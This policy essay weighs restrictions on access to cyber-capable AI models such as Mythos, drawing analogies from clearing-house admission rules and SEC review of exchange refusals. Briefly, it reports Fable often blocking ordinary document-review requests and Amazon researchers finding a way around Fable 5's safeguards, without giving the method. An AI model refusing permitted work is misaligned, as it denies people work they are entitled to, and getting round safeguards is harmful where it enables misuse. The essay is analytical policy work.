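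Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers who use flaws that are already public. A published fix shows where the flaw was, and AI makes it quicker to study. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes a case in free medical-records software used by an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers. VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in the software on 8 November, and attacks on test systems it had set up began the next day.

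A head start for software companies therefore covers only part of the time that defenders need. Microsoft can write a patch in that time, but a clinic is still exposed until somebody installs it. Thousands of extra patches may even make things worse for a clinic with one part-time technician.

### How long a restriction is useful

Restricting a model delays attackers only until they can get an equivalent elsewhere. On the old trend, closed models would have reached the level of Mythos Preview around November 2026, seven months after its release. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months on Epoch AI's estimate, or six to nine months on an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert. On these figures, a free equivalent would arrive between February and August 2027, 10 to 16 months after Glasswing began. The full range of Epoch AI's estimate widens this to 6 to 22 months.

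This calculation assumes that open-weight models trail by as much in hacking as in everything else. They may trail by more. RUSI reports that closed models keep an advantage in the most difficult attacks, although open ones have nearly caught up on some tests. For easier work there may be no delay. In the Fable 5 dispute, for example, Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws.

Restricting access to a model begins to do harm once an equivalent model is freely available. Criminals can download the free model, while a closed provider still refuses requests from the law-abiding companies that rely on it. So a restriction should expire once attackers can get equivalent capabilities elsewhere, and the provider should test regularly whether they can.

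A year of restricted access is useful if defenders use the time well. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but objects that governments are focusing on control and neglecting resilience. The Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027, the year in which a free equivalent of Mythos is most likely to appear.

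### Copying

Distillation gives providers a reason to restrict access even when no customer intends harm. Leicht argues that developers such as China's DeepSeek stay only six to nine months behind the leaders partly by distilling their models. If competitors can copy each model within six months, the provider has only those six months to earn back what it spent on development.

The provider bears most of the loss, so this is primarily a commercial argument. But copies may lack the original's safeguards, and copying gives defenders less time to prepare. If open-weight developers can't buy answers from a restricted model, they will probably take longer to match it.

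Copying a model requires a very large number of its answers, so the obvious defences are volume limits, identity checks and monitoring for suspicious patterns. Excluding a ten-person security firm would do almost nothing to prevent copying. Leicht notes that many employees of leading AI companies think usage policies and monitoring would solve the problem.

At first, Anthropic normally told Fable 5 users when an older model was answering a blocked request. According to the Stimson Center, the company did not tell them when the safeguard against copying was the cause. A secret downgrade might have tricked somebody trying to copy the model into collecting inferior answers, but it could equally have led an honest researcher to publish results about the wrong model. After AI researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible on 11 June, two days after the release.

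### Releases that cannot be undone

A developer can never recall a model's published weights, because anyone may have kept a copy. It can shut off a model offered only through an API, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of the government's letter in June. But Anthropic could not take back anything users had already learned, such as the location of a flaw.

The value of delaying a release depends on whether the release can be reversed. Suppose a month of extra testing costs customers $100 million in delayed benefits and has a 5% chance of revealing a serious fault. If the fault would cause $5 billion of damage after an irreversible release, testing saves $250 million on average and is worth the delay. If the provider could close the API after $1 billion of damage, testing saves only $50 million on average and isn't worth the delay. Irreversibility is therefore a strong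 reason to be cautious about publishing weights, but a much weaker reason to keep customers off a monitored API.

Restrictions are easier to undo than releases, at least in principle. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages because it feared that people would use it for propaganda. It published the full model nine months later. But companies can also make a habit of staged release. RUSI sees the staged releases of 2026 as the consolidation of a business model that began with GPT-2.

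### Small defenders

The companies that Anthropic admitted first were already good at security. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls such organisations "keystone defenders" and treats critical organisations with weak security as a separate group that needs its own plan. A small hospital or a town's water company would belong in that second group. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security start-up Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restrictions can widen the gap between these organisations and richer ones. Aisle has an interest in the question because it works on using AI to find flaws, but the concern is widespread. *the dual use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even if defensive AI improves faster than offensive AI, small organisations could still end up worse off if they never receive the defensive AI.

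Nearly everyone uses software from Microsoft, Apple, Google and Cisco, so when one of these companies fixes a flaw in its software, it protects millions of people who could never have used Mythos themselves. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* accepts that these programmes have broad benefits, but finds that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seem less involved.

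Anthropic has responded by helping small projects directly. Since October, its free scanning service has searched open-source software for any project that signs up. This avoids giving out the model but creates work for maintainers, who received nearly 5,000 unchecked reports at their projects' request. VulnCheck counted 34 reports published by curl's maintainers, who rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor flaws. OpenAI prefers to give more people direct access to its models, with safeguards that vary by tier. An article in Lawfare criticises both companies for lacking a concrete plan to turn access into protection for the organisations that need it most.

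A small hospital that won a legal right to use Mythos would gain little unless it could also hire someone to act on the results. A duty to provide access would do more for the small security companies that hospitals pay for protection. Axios describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage among such firms, alongside talent and data.

### Allied countries

The June directive cut off users in Britain, France and Japan as abruptly as those in hostile countries. RUSI warns that episodes like this encourage governments to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones. A British group that includes the defence company BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

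Restricting access can also harm US security by pushing cautious customers towards models that Washington has no influence over. Anthropic monitors a foreign bank's use of Claude, but nobody monitors a bank that runs Qwen on its own computers.

Leicht suggests that allies bargain for access in advance. A country could offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of access to frontier models. This would amount to a private access duty, which the country could enforce by cutting off the power if a company broke its promise. Countries without spare energy would have little to offer.

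### Outside researchers

Restrictions justified on safety grounds can obstruct safety research. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, one researcher wrote that cybersecurity safeguards had become a "huge issue" for work on controlling AI systems, even with the publicly available Opus 4.8. Another, who works on strategy, found that Fable often blocked requests to review documents. Security researchers can apply for fewer restrictions, but one participant knew of no equivalent programme for research on AI itself.

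Some outsiders get the access they need. OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards so that METR could test it before release. But evaluators mostly depend on the provider's goodwill for access, which can make them reluctant to complain. Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether an evaluator should reveal that it has special access, because other organisations might then pester the provider for the same.

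The loss affects everybody who relies on the research. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Anthropic had missed, which they could do only because they had access. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a critic who complained that Anthropic had announced a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. Public evidence had to accumulate for two months before Epoch AI could answer part of that complaint.

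### Power

Excluding people from one model for two months does limited harm. The larger worry is that a few companies and one government could always have better AI than everyone else. They would learn of other people's weaknesses first, and their businesses could pull ahead in every industry that uses AI. They would also decide which questions everyone else may ask. Their advantage would grow with each new model if it helped them build the next one faster.

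Those who control access can also use it for other purposes. Leicht expects the US government to use frontier models as leverage in trade disputes. He also points to a conflict of interest at the National Security Agency, which collects undisclosed software flaws for spying and might want to use the ones a new model can find before anyone fixes them. The Stimson Center notes that the June export controls followed a public clash between Anthropic and the government over military use of Claude, which made it hard to tell whether the controls were a safety measure or a punishment. RUSI adds that companies that negotiate alone are easy to pressure, and that being a government's trusted partner may be commercially valuable enough to make them compliant.

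Supporters of restriction can argue that open release also gives power to dangerous people, including criminals and hostile governments, and that a few companies are easier to supervise than thousands. They can also say that the worst predictions have not come true. Anthropic has widened access since April, and it sells Fable to the public. But it did so under competitive pressure from OpenAI and open-weight models. The concentration argument is about a time when one company or government no longer faces that pressure, when it may be too late to introduce an access duty.

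### Telling safety from commercial advantage

Many restrictions protect both the public and the provider's profits. Profit alone is no reason to forbid a restriction, because a dangerous capability is just as dangerous when withholding it is profitable. But a court or regulator should demand better evidence for a restriction when the provider gains from it, and some of that evidence is easy to observe.

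| Restriction | Possible harm to others | Benefit to the provider | Revealing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only vetted users get Mythos | Attacks on other people's software | Saves scarce chips and favours large customers | Whether equally qualified small firms get in as quickly |
| No outside security products in which customers write their own prompts | Unvetted people could use the model indirectly | Protects Claude Security | Whether Claude Security follows the same rule |
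| No training of competing models on answers | Copies without safeguards | Protects the provider's models from competition | Whether the ban covers harmless, specialised models |
| Safeguards on AI research in Fable | Dangerous AI systems developed with its help | Slows competing developers | Whether comparable competitors and the provider's own partners face the same limits |
| Separate charges for outside tools on a subscription | None apparent | Saves chips and favours Claude Code | Whether equally heavy use costs the same in Claude Code |

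The provider's own product is usually the best comparison, unless the provider can show that its own controls are better. Changes in a restriction over time are also evidence of its purpose. A safety restriction should loosen when an equally capable model becomes freely available, whereas a restriction that protects profits may tighten then because the provider has more competition.

Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, which suggests that its fears were sincere. This evidence is less reliable than it looks, because the restriction may have cost Anthropic much less revenue than it seemed to. Leicht reports that the company was so short of computing capacity that it was looking for space in data centres belonging to its competitor xAI, so it may not have been able to serve many more customers anyway.

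## Eligibility rules based on risk

A clearing house may want to refuse an applicant because the applicant could default, or because existing members don't want another competitor. International standards allow refusals based on risk but not refusals meant to keep out competitors, and they limit what admission criteria may contain in an attempt to separate the two.

### Principle 18 and the test for payment systems

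Principle 18 of CPSS and IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012) requires admission criteria that are objective, public and based on risk, and that permit fair and open access. A clearing house should choose the criteria that restrict access least while still controlling the risk well enough. It must also keep checking that members meet the criteria.

Suppose a clearing house fears that a small firm will take on more trades than it can pay for. It could refuse every firm with less than $1 billion of capital, or admit the firm and limit the size of its trades. Under Principle 18, the limit is preferable if it controls the risk equally well.

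Several countries have put the principle into binding rules. New Zealand did so in the Financial Markets Authority's *Standard 18 Access and participation requirements*. Switzerland's *Federal Act on Financial Market Infrastructures and Market Conduct* allows a restriction that improves safety or efficiency only if no other measure would have the same effect. It also allows a restriction if the applicant's characteristics could endanger the system or its members, but does not mention alternatives in that case. According to the ITU, many central banks also apply some or all of the principles to everyday payment systems.

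EU law has a similar test for payment systems, which move money between banks and other payment companies. Under Article 35 of the Payment Services Directive of 2015, these systems may restrict access only as much as necessary to guard against specific risks, such as a participant failing to settle its payments. They may not exclude a company because of its legal status, for example by admitting only banks. But the article exempted the most important systems, and payment companies had to reach those through a bank until the EU changed the law in 2024. An AI access duty that exempted the most dangerous models would have the same weakness, because those are the models that providers restrict.

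### A minimum set too high

Swaps are contracts to exchange payments, such as a fixed rate of interest for a variable one. Cameron's *A clash over CCP membership* reports that in early 2011 two large clearing houses for swaps, SwapClear and Ice Trust, admitted only firms with at least $5 billion of capital. The Chicago group CME required $1 billion for interest-rate swaps. The usual minimum for futures, a simpler product, was $5 million.

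Smaller brokers said that the big dealers were keeping a profitable business to themselves. The dealers replied that they would have to share the losses if a weak member failed. Both arguments were plausible, and nobody could settle the dispute by looking at the minimums. The head of CME's clearing house told Cameron that the minimums had no mathematical formula behind them, although she thought swaps warranted higher ones because swaps are harder to price and sell.

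In October 2011 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, voted 3–2 to cap the minimum capital that clearing houses can require of firms that clear swaps at $50 million. The CFTC said that 38 brokers would qualify, according to *Dealers see danger in CFTC's $50m clearing capital limit*. The CFTC explained in *Derivatives Clearing Organization General Provisions and Core Principles* (2011) that it chose the figure after reviewing brokers' capital. Dealers' groups had suggested $300 million or $1 billion. At the five clearing houses the CFTC examined, a $300 million minimum would have cut the number of eligible firms by 38–51%, and a $1 billion minimum by 62–65%.

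The other duties that came with the ceiling still apply, and eCFR's *Participant and product eligibility* sets them out. A clearing house must admit everyone who meets its criteria. It may not require a minimum volume of swaps, and it must scale its capital requirements to the risk each member poses. It may exclude a type of firm only if it can show that credit risk or operational weakness makes the exclusion necessary.

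The ceiling had problems. CME was asking each swaps member for an initial $50 million towards its default fund, the shared pool that pays when a defaulter's collateral runs out, so a firm with $50 million of capital would have had nothing left. O'Malia (2011), one of the two commissioners who voted against the rule, pointed out in *Statement of Dissent, Final Rulemaking On Derivatives Clearing Organizations* that a single trade in a common credit index often had a face value of $50 million. The possible loss on such a trade is much smaller. His better argument was that a clearing house could evade the rule by admitting small firms and then limiting their trades so tightly that they could do no significant business. One clearing house had already lowered its minimum to $100 million while adding a requirement based on customers' funds, and at least two brokers complained that the addition was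 unfair.

MF Global, one of the firms that wanted to join, went bankrupt 13 days after the vote, having made very large bets on European government debt. Its failure does not clearly vindicate the dealers, because it had more than $1 billion of equity and might have met a much higher minimum too. The ceiling did not transform the market, since a few large banks still clear most swaps for clients.

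### One trader at Nasdaq

Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded electricity contracts for himself, was a direct member of Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm. He had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. In September 2018 they moved sharply apart, he could not supply the extra collateral he owed, and Nasdaq declared him in default.

His collateral did not cover the losses. The clearing house's own capital covered €7 million of the €114 million shortfall, according to *A tale of two CCPs*, and the default fund covered the rest, which used up two-thirds of the fund. The other members, who included municipalities, had two business days to make up the loss or face default themselves, as Buli reported for Reuters. A member's size is evidently a poor guide to the danger it poses. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, clearing houses dealt with all but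 one of its portfolios without exhausting its collateral, according to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018). One of those portfolios contained swaps with a face value of $9 trillion.

Finansinspektionen, Sweden's financial regulator, examined Nasdaq Clearing's admission rules in *Warning and administrative fine* (2021). Nasdaq Clearing set a minimum amount of capital for each category of member, but did not relate it to the size of a member's positions or limit those positions. Its other criteria required a "suitable" organisation and "sufficient" competence, but no document defined these terms. Nasdaq Clearing could also exempt any applicant it considered suitable. It checked members' capital once a year, using their latest annual reports, and never rechecked whether they had the staff and systems they needed.

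Finansinspektionen found that such vague wording risked letting the clearing house ask too little of its members and treat applicants unequally. The criteria did not keep out the dangerous applicant in this case, although vague criteria are sometimes defended as a way to keep discretion over such applicants. OpenAI's criterion for Daybreak, an applicant's ability to strengthen the security "ecosystem", could create the same risks of lax requirements and unequal treatment.

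The regulator fined Nasdaq Clearing SEK 300 million, which a court later reduced to SEK 250 million, according to Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*. The fine also covered other violations, including the ten months Nasdaq took to dispose of the positions. Better admission rules might not have prevented the whole loss. FX Markets' *Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches* reported that many other members' losses exceeded their collateral in the same period, so Nasdaq may have been requiring too little collateral from all its members.

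SwapClear in London and Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm both set a flat minimum for membership. SwapClear's rule kept out firms that would have posed little risk, while Nasdaq Clearing's let in a man whose positions were too big for his fortune. A limit tied to each member's positions would have helped in both cases.

### Brokers who let clients in

Some brokers used to let clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without first checking the orders. The SEC ended this with the Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010. The broker's systems must now block an order before it reaches the exchange if it exceeds a preset financial limit or looks like a mistake. The broker must also restrict access to people it has approved. With narrow exceptions, it must control these checks itself.

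The rule also covers a broker's own systems. Knight Capital, one of the largest American brokers, was the first to face a penalty under it. On 1 August 2012 Knight began using new software that a technician had installed on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held an old program, which the new orders accidentally triggered. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of its own and made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

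The SEC found that Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had never connected the limit to the system that sent orders. Automated emails had mentioned the error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in 2013.

Knight had a strong incentive to get its controls right because it bore the loss itself. A company that resells access to a dangerous AI model has a weaker one, because most of the damage would fall on other people. A regulator or provider should therefore test a reseller's controls before the reseller starts selling access, rather than rely on a written policy or the threat of a fine.

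### Criteria for a restricted model

A provider that followed Principle 18 would have to show how each criterion reduces a particular danger. Five kinds of criteria seem defensible for models such as Mythos.

Identity is the simplest requirement. The provider needs to know who each applicant is and, for a company, who controls it, because a group banned under one name can register under another. The provider should accept several kinds of proof, as Anthropic does for security firms without a recognised credential.

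Legitimate need is harder to judge, and clearing offers little guidance. A clearing house does not ask why a firm wants to trade, and the CFTC forbids it from requiring a minimum trading volume. An AI provider that judges need will see its competitors' business plans and decide which are worthwhile. The provider should ask only whether the applicant does work that requires the restricted capability, and accept a contract or a record of past work as proof. A two-person firm that tests hospital networks has the same need as CrowdStrike, even if its work protects fewer people. A new firm has neither contracts nor a record, so it needs another route, such as a supervised trial.

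Security matters because a thief who steals an approved customer's account can do everything the customer could. Security requirements should grow with the level of access. It is reasonable to ask a firm that tests power grids to use a separate, closely guarded computer system, but the same demand would shut out most people who analyse malware. Small firms could hire someone to meet the standard for them. Small brokers proposed something similar for clearing, where members must help take over a defaulter's trades. Dealers objected that hired help might be unavailable in a crisis, but CME was willing to consider the arrangement if it would work under stress.

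Monitoring would serve the purpose of a position limit, which Nasdaq Clearing lacked. A new customer could start with a small allowance and a narrow set of tasks, and both could expand as its record grew. The provider would look for changes in behaviour all year, not just when approval came up for renewal. A less restrictive method for a bank or hospital with strict confidentiality rules might be to keep the logs on its own computers and let the provider inspect them after an alert.

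Someone planning an attack could divide the work among several AI providers so that none of them noticed. The CFTC faced a similar problem when it proposed its ceiling. LCH, which ran SwapClear, objected that a firm could use the same $50 million to join several clearing houses. The CFTC answered that some clearing houses shared information about members' payments and that it would monitor members' total exposure itself. AI providers could share warnings about suspicious customers, but one provider's mistake could then shut an honest customer out of all of them.

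Liability for onward access would follow the Market Access Rule, and resale would be less restricted than it is under Anthropic's and OpenAI's current limits. A reseller could let customers write their own prompts if it verified their identities, filtered their requests before they reached the model, kept logs and could cut off any customer immediately. The reseller would be liable for harm that these controls should have prevented, so it would probably need insurance. A legislature might have to cap the insurance a provider could demand, because a high requirement could exclude small firms as effectively as SwapClear's $5 billion requirement did.

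Eligibility criteria should cover risks that the applicant poses, so they should not include a provider's shortage of chips. A Kansas City clearing house asked the CFTC to let it limit its membership because it might lack the capacity to serve every member. The CFTC refused because any clearing house could use such a limit to evade open access, but it offered to consider exemptions for clearing houses that could prove they lacked capacity. A provider short of chips could admit every qualified customer and give each a smaller allowance.

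### Besanson's fourth duty

Besanson's fourth duty, which covers restricted models, has the three requirements that Glasswing supposedly met: published reasons, access for everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and a path to wider release. The provider must publish its reasons before the restriction takes effect. An audit must check who is included, and leaving out competitors for commercial reasons would count as discrimination. The conditions for wider release must be technical, and the provider must review them periodically. If the provider meets these requirements, the law would presume that a genuine safety restriction is legitimate.

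In April, Glasswing fully met only the first requirement. No outsider audited its membership, and the detailed rules that Anthropic issued in October still don't provide for an audit. Besanson credits Anthropic with committing to release such models broadly once it had suitable safeguards, and Anthropic kept that promise in June with Fable 5. But "suitable safeguards" is not a technical condition that an outsider could check, so a less scrupulous provider could make the same promise and restrict access indefinitely by claiming that its safeguards were not yet suitable.

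The duty also lacks the most useful part of Principle 18, the requirement to choose the least restrictive measure that works. Without it, a provider could publish its reasons, treat all qualified applicants alike and set out a path to release, while still imposing a much stricter limit than the danger required. Legislators should add this requirement.

Besanson's restriction score, which triggers scrutiny above 0.2, is the tier gap multiplied by partner exclusivity. The tier gap is the restricted model's lead over the best public model, as a share of the restricted model's score:

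tier gap = (restricted score − public score) ÷ restricted score

If the restricted model scores 80 on a test and the public one scores 60, the gap is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. Partner exclusivity is the share of paying customers who cannot use the restricted model. For Glasswing, Besanson puts the gap in security work at 0.25 to 0.40 and exclusivity at 0.95.

Besanson's exclusivity figure of 0.95 is wrong on the paper's own data. The paper counts about 12 partners and more than 300,000 business customers, which makes exclusivity higher than 0.9999. It would be 0.95 only if Anthropic had 240 customers. The error barely changes the score, but the measure also has a weakness. It counts all of Anthropic's customers, and nearly all of them have no use for a hacking model, so exclusivity fell only to about 0.999 when Anthropic expanded Glasswing to more than 200 organisations in June.

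Exclusivity would work better as a measure if it counted only qualified customers. If 2,000 firms met the published criteria and the provider admitted 200, exclusivity would be 0.9. If it admitted 1,800, exclusivity would be 0.1. With a tier gap of 0.4, the score would drop from 0.36 in the first case to 0.04 in the second.

The tier gap depends even more on the choice of test. On the science test that Anthropic reported for its newest models, the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 is about 0.01. On OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, the gap between its specialised model and its general one was 0.98, mostly because the general model's safeguards refused the requests. Besanson accepts that the size of the gap varies with the test but argues that the incentive to exclude rivals exists anyway. That is true, but a regulator that acts when the gap exceeds 0.2 must measure it accurately.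 It would have to choose the test in advance and decide whether a refusal counts as a lack of ability.

### What screening is worth

In this hypothetical example, screening applicants is better than opening a model to everyone or closing it completely. Of 1,000 applicants, 990 are honest and would each gain $1 million from access. The other 10 would each cause $200 million of harm. Screening stops 9 of these 10 but wrongly refuses 5% of the honest applicants.

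Open access produces $990 million of gains and $2,000 million of harm, a net loss of $1,010 million. Closing the model produces neither gains nor harm. With screening, honest users gain $940.5 million and the one malicious user who gets through does $200 million of harm, a net gain of $740.5 million. Screening is the best of the three policies with these figures, but the best policy depends on the amount of harm.

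| Harm per malicious user | Open access | Screening | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $980 million | $939.5 million | 0 |
| $5.5 million | $935 million | $935 million | 0 |
| $200 million | −$1,010 million | $740.5 million | 0 |
| $1,000 million | −$9,010 million | −$59.5 million | 0 |

If each malicious user would cause less than $5.5 million of harm, screening loses more through wrongful refusals than it saves by preventing harm. Above about $940 million, the harm from the one malicious user who passes screening outweighs the benefits to all the honest users, so closure is the better option. Better monitoring would raise that upper limit. If the provider noticed the malicious user in time to prevent half the harm, screening would be worth $840.5 million in the main example, and closure would be better only above about $1.9 billion of harm per malicious user.

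Wrongful refusals cost $49.5 million here, much less than the malicious user does. That figure leaves out the harm to competition. If the 50 or so refused firms were mostly small rivals of the provider's own product, their customers would also face higher prices and less choice. The total also doesn't show who bears the cost, so a refused firm needs a way to challenge the decision even when screening works well overall.

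Besanson expresses the same trade-off as a formula but makes a mistake with a sign. The paper adds the harm that a restriction fails to prevent when it should subtract it. The correct version is:

net benefit = market benefit − harm under open access × (1 − share of harm prevented)

For screening in this example, that is 940.5 − 2,000 × (1 − 0.9), or $740.5 million. Besanson's version would give $1,140.5 million for screening and $990 million for open access, as if the malicious users did no harm. The paper is still right that a restriction can be worthwhile if it prevents enough damage.

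None of Besanson's three requirements would show what share of the harm a restriction prevents. A regulator could estimate how often a provider accepts impostors and refuses honest applicants by hiring people to submit realistic false applications, along with genuine ones from small firms that meet the criteria. The harm each impostor could do is much harder to estimate, and evidence on misuse is still too limited to say where most capabilities belong in the table.

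### Impostors, collateral and secret thresholds

Publishing criteria tells impostors what to fake. The example suggests this is a serious objection to publishing them for the most dangerous models. Even if publication ended all wrongful refusals, it would gain only $49.5 million, while one more successful impostor would cause $200 million of harm. If each impostor could do only $10 million of harm, publication would be worth the risk.

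Publishing eligibility criteria helps impostors less when the criteria are hard to fake. A clearing house can publish its capital requirement because knowing the figure does not help a firm raise the money. An AI provider can likewise ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a professional certificate that it confirms with the issuer or a reference from a client that it contacts directly. It can still keep its fraud checks secret, just as a bank lists the documents needed to open an account but does not disclose how it spots forgeries.

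The lack of collateral is a harder problem. A clearing member has a reason to be careful because it could lose its deposit. An AI customer could post a bond, but one large enough to cover $200 million of harm would cost about $10 million a year at 5% interest. No honest applicant would pay that to gain $1 million, but someone working for a hostile government might.

Limits on use can replace part of what collateral does, because they limit the possible damage in advance. They work well against harm that takes thousands of requests, such as attacking many companies at once, but do little if a single answer is enough, as it could be with a method for making a dangerous virus. For such capabilities, the provider could do the work itself and hand over only the safe results. Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software already works roughly like this. Similarly, in clearing, a firm that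 cannot qualify as a member can still have its trades cleared through a member.

Governments may also keep the thresholds for restricting a model classified, as the US government has done with its test of hacking ability. Applicants only need to know that the model is restricted and what they must prove to get access. A government can publish both without revealing details of the test, such as how many simulated attacks the model completed. Sometimes the reason for refusing an applicant will also be secret, for example because an intelligence agency has linked a company to a foreign government. Published criteria cannot help that applicant, which would need an independent reviewer with permission to see the evidence.

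## Supervision and the right to challenge a refusal

A customer refused by an AI provider has little recourse if the provider doesn't have to explain the refusal and nobody else can review it. American exchanges have to explain their refusals, and the SEC can overturn them. Since April 2026, companies and officials have proposed bodies to supervise the safety of frontier AI models, but none of the published descriptions includes a way for a refused customer to complain to these bodies.

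### How exchange customers challenge a refusal

An exchange that wants to change a rule files the change with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments. For an important change, the SEC usually has 45 days from publication, or 90 if it needs longer, to approve it or start proceedings on whether to reject it. Those proceedings must end within 240 days of publication. Minor changes, such as those to fees, take effect at once.

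Exchanges cannot avoid this process by putting a restriction in a contract. In 2004 the SEC set aside limits that the New York Stock Exchange had placed on how Bloomberg, a data company, could display one of the exchange's data feeds. The exchange had written the limits into its contracts without filing them as rules. AI providers put nearly all their restrictions in contracts.

Under section 6(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, an exchange that is considering refusing someone membership or access to a service must tell them the specific grounds and hear their answer. If it still refuses, it must state its grounds in writing. Section 19(d) requires it to notify the SEC, and the applicant then has 30 days to ask for a review. Under section 19(f), the SEC asks:

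- Do the stated grounds exist in fact?
- Did the exchange follow its own rules?
- Are those rules, and the way the exchange applied them, consistent with the purposes of the Act?

The SEC must set the refusal aside if any answer is no, or if the refusal burdens competition in a way that is not necessary or appropriate to the Act's purposes. Section 19(e) provides similar review of fines and other penalties. Applicants who lose at the SEC can go to a federal appeals court.

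The procedure covers only decisions about particular people or firms, which is why SIFMA could not use it against general data fees. A refusal also stays in force during the review unless the SEC suspends it, and the Act sets no deadline for the SEC's decision.

### A broker who lost his wires

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange. They depended on private wires to member firms for quotes and trades in shares not listed on the exchange. The exchange provisionally approved the connections in 1958, but in February 1959, without warning Silver, it ordered its members to cut them off. He asked why several times, but the exchange refused to give a reason. His business shrank. The SEC had no power at the time to review the decision.

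Silver sued under antitrust law, and the Supreme Court ruled for him in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). Competitors who agree to stop dealing with someone normally break that law. The exchange argued that the Securities Exchange Act required it to police its members' dealings. The Court accepted that this duty could excuse some collective refusals, but only as far as necessary to make the Act work. Cutting Silver off without notice, an explanation or a chance to reply was not necessary. The Court reasoned that an exchange is less likely to act from anticompetitive motives if it must defend its reasons, and that judges can't assess those reasons if the exchange doesn't give them.

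The Court did not decide whether Silver was fit to have the wires. The exchange may have had a good reason to refuse them, and a fair hearing might have ended the same way.

An AI customer could rarely rely on *Silver*, because a provider acting alone has no agreement with its competitors. The Court also limited the case in 1985, when it held that a buying cooperative did not break antitrust law merely by expelling a member without a hearing. *Silver* would matter more if several providers shared a blacklist or let a joint body decide which customers were safe.

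### Windsurf and OpenAI

Windsurf, a coding tool that let its users choose among models, lost most of its direct access to Claude in June 2025. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice, although Windsurf wanted to pay for the full capacity. Anthropic had also declined to supply Claude 4 directly when it came out in May. Press reports at the time said OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publicly that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for lasting partners.

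Windsurf stopped offering Claude to its free users and let other users connect their own Anthropic accounts. It could look for capacity elsewhere, but it had no independent body to appeal to. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf fell through in July. Cognition, another AI company, bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude.

Anthropic would probably have lost a review like the one in section 19(f). OpenAI never owned Windsurf, so the refusal rested mainly on something that had not happened. Anthropic had not published a rule that customers would lose access when a competitor offered to buy them. It also sold Claude Code, a rival product, so the burden on competition was obvious. Its shortage of capacity was a better argument, but Anthropic would have had to show that it was making comparable cuts elsewhere.

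Weeks later, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude. It said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using Claude ahead of the launch of GPT-5. The terms forbade customers from building competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rival models was industry standard. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. A reviewer could have examined the written rule and the disputed fact, but deciding whether the rule itself was acceptable would have been harder.

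| Case | Notice | Reasons | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver, 1959 | None | Refused | None at the SEC; he won in court four years later |
| Windsurf, 2025 | Less than five days, according to Windsurf | Explained publicly by a co-founder | None |
| OpenAI, 2025 | None reported | Breach of terms | None |
| Customer refused by an exchange today | Required, with a chance to reply | Required in writing | SEC, then a federal appeals court |

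### Access during an appeal

An appeal does little for a customer that goes out of business before winning it. The D.C. Circuit considered this problem in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers, wanted to expel a broker through a fast procedure, before the SEC had reviewed the case. According to *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), the court held at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not do this, because expulsion could end the firm's business.

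The same principle would have kept Windsurf connected until an independent review of the decision was complete, but applying it to every AI customer would be dangerous. Suppose a review takes three weeks, and a company disconnected for that time would lose $3 million. If 30% of such decisions turn out to be wrong, immediate disconnection causes $900,000 of unjustified damage on average. In a commercial dispute, keeping the customer connected costs the provider little, since the customer is still paying. But if there is a 1% chance that the customer will use those three weeks to cause $200 million of damage, keeping it connected costs society $2 million on average.

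Existing customers should therefore keep their access during an appeal unless the provider has specific evidence of danger. Exchange law similarly lets an exchange immediately suspend a member whose finances make it unsafe for the member to continue, but the exchange must then promptly offer a hearing. New applicants for a restricted model would not get access during an appeal, because nobody has checked them yet.

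Deadlines matter more in AI than in finance. If a provider released a new model every 60 days, it would release four during a 240-day proceeding. Frazier suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for reviewing decisions that keep a developer's model off the market. Customers who are refused access need such deadlines at least as much.

### Proposals for an AI version of FINRA

FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms and inspects them. Membership is compulsory, and the SEC must approve the rules. In April, Thomas (2026) proposed a similar body for AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. The body would cover only catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors.

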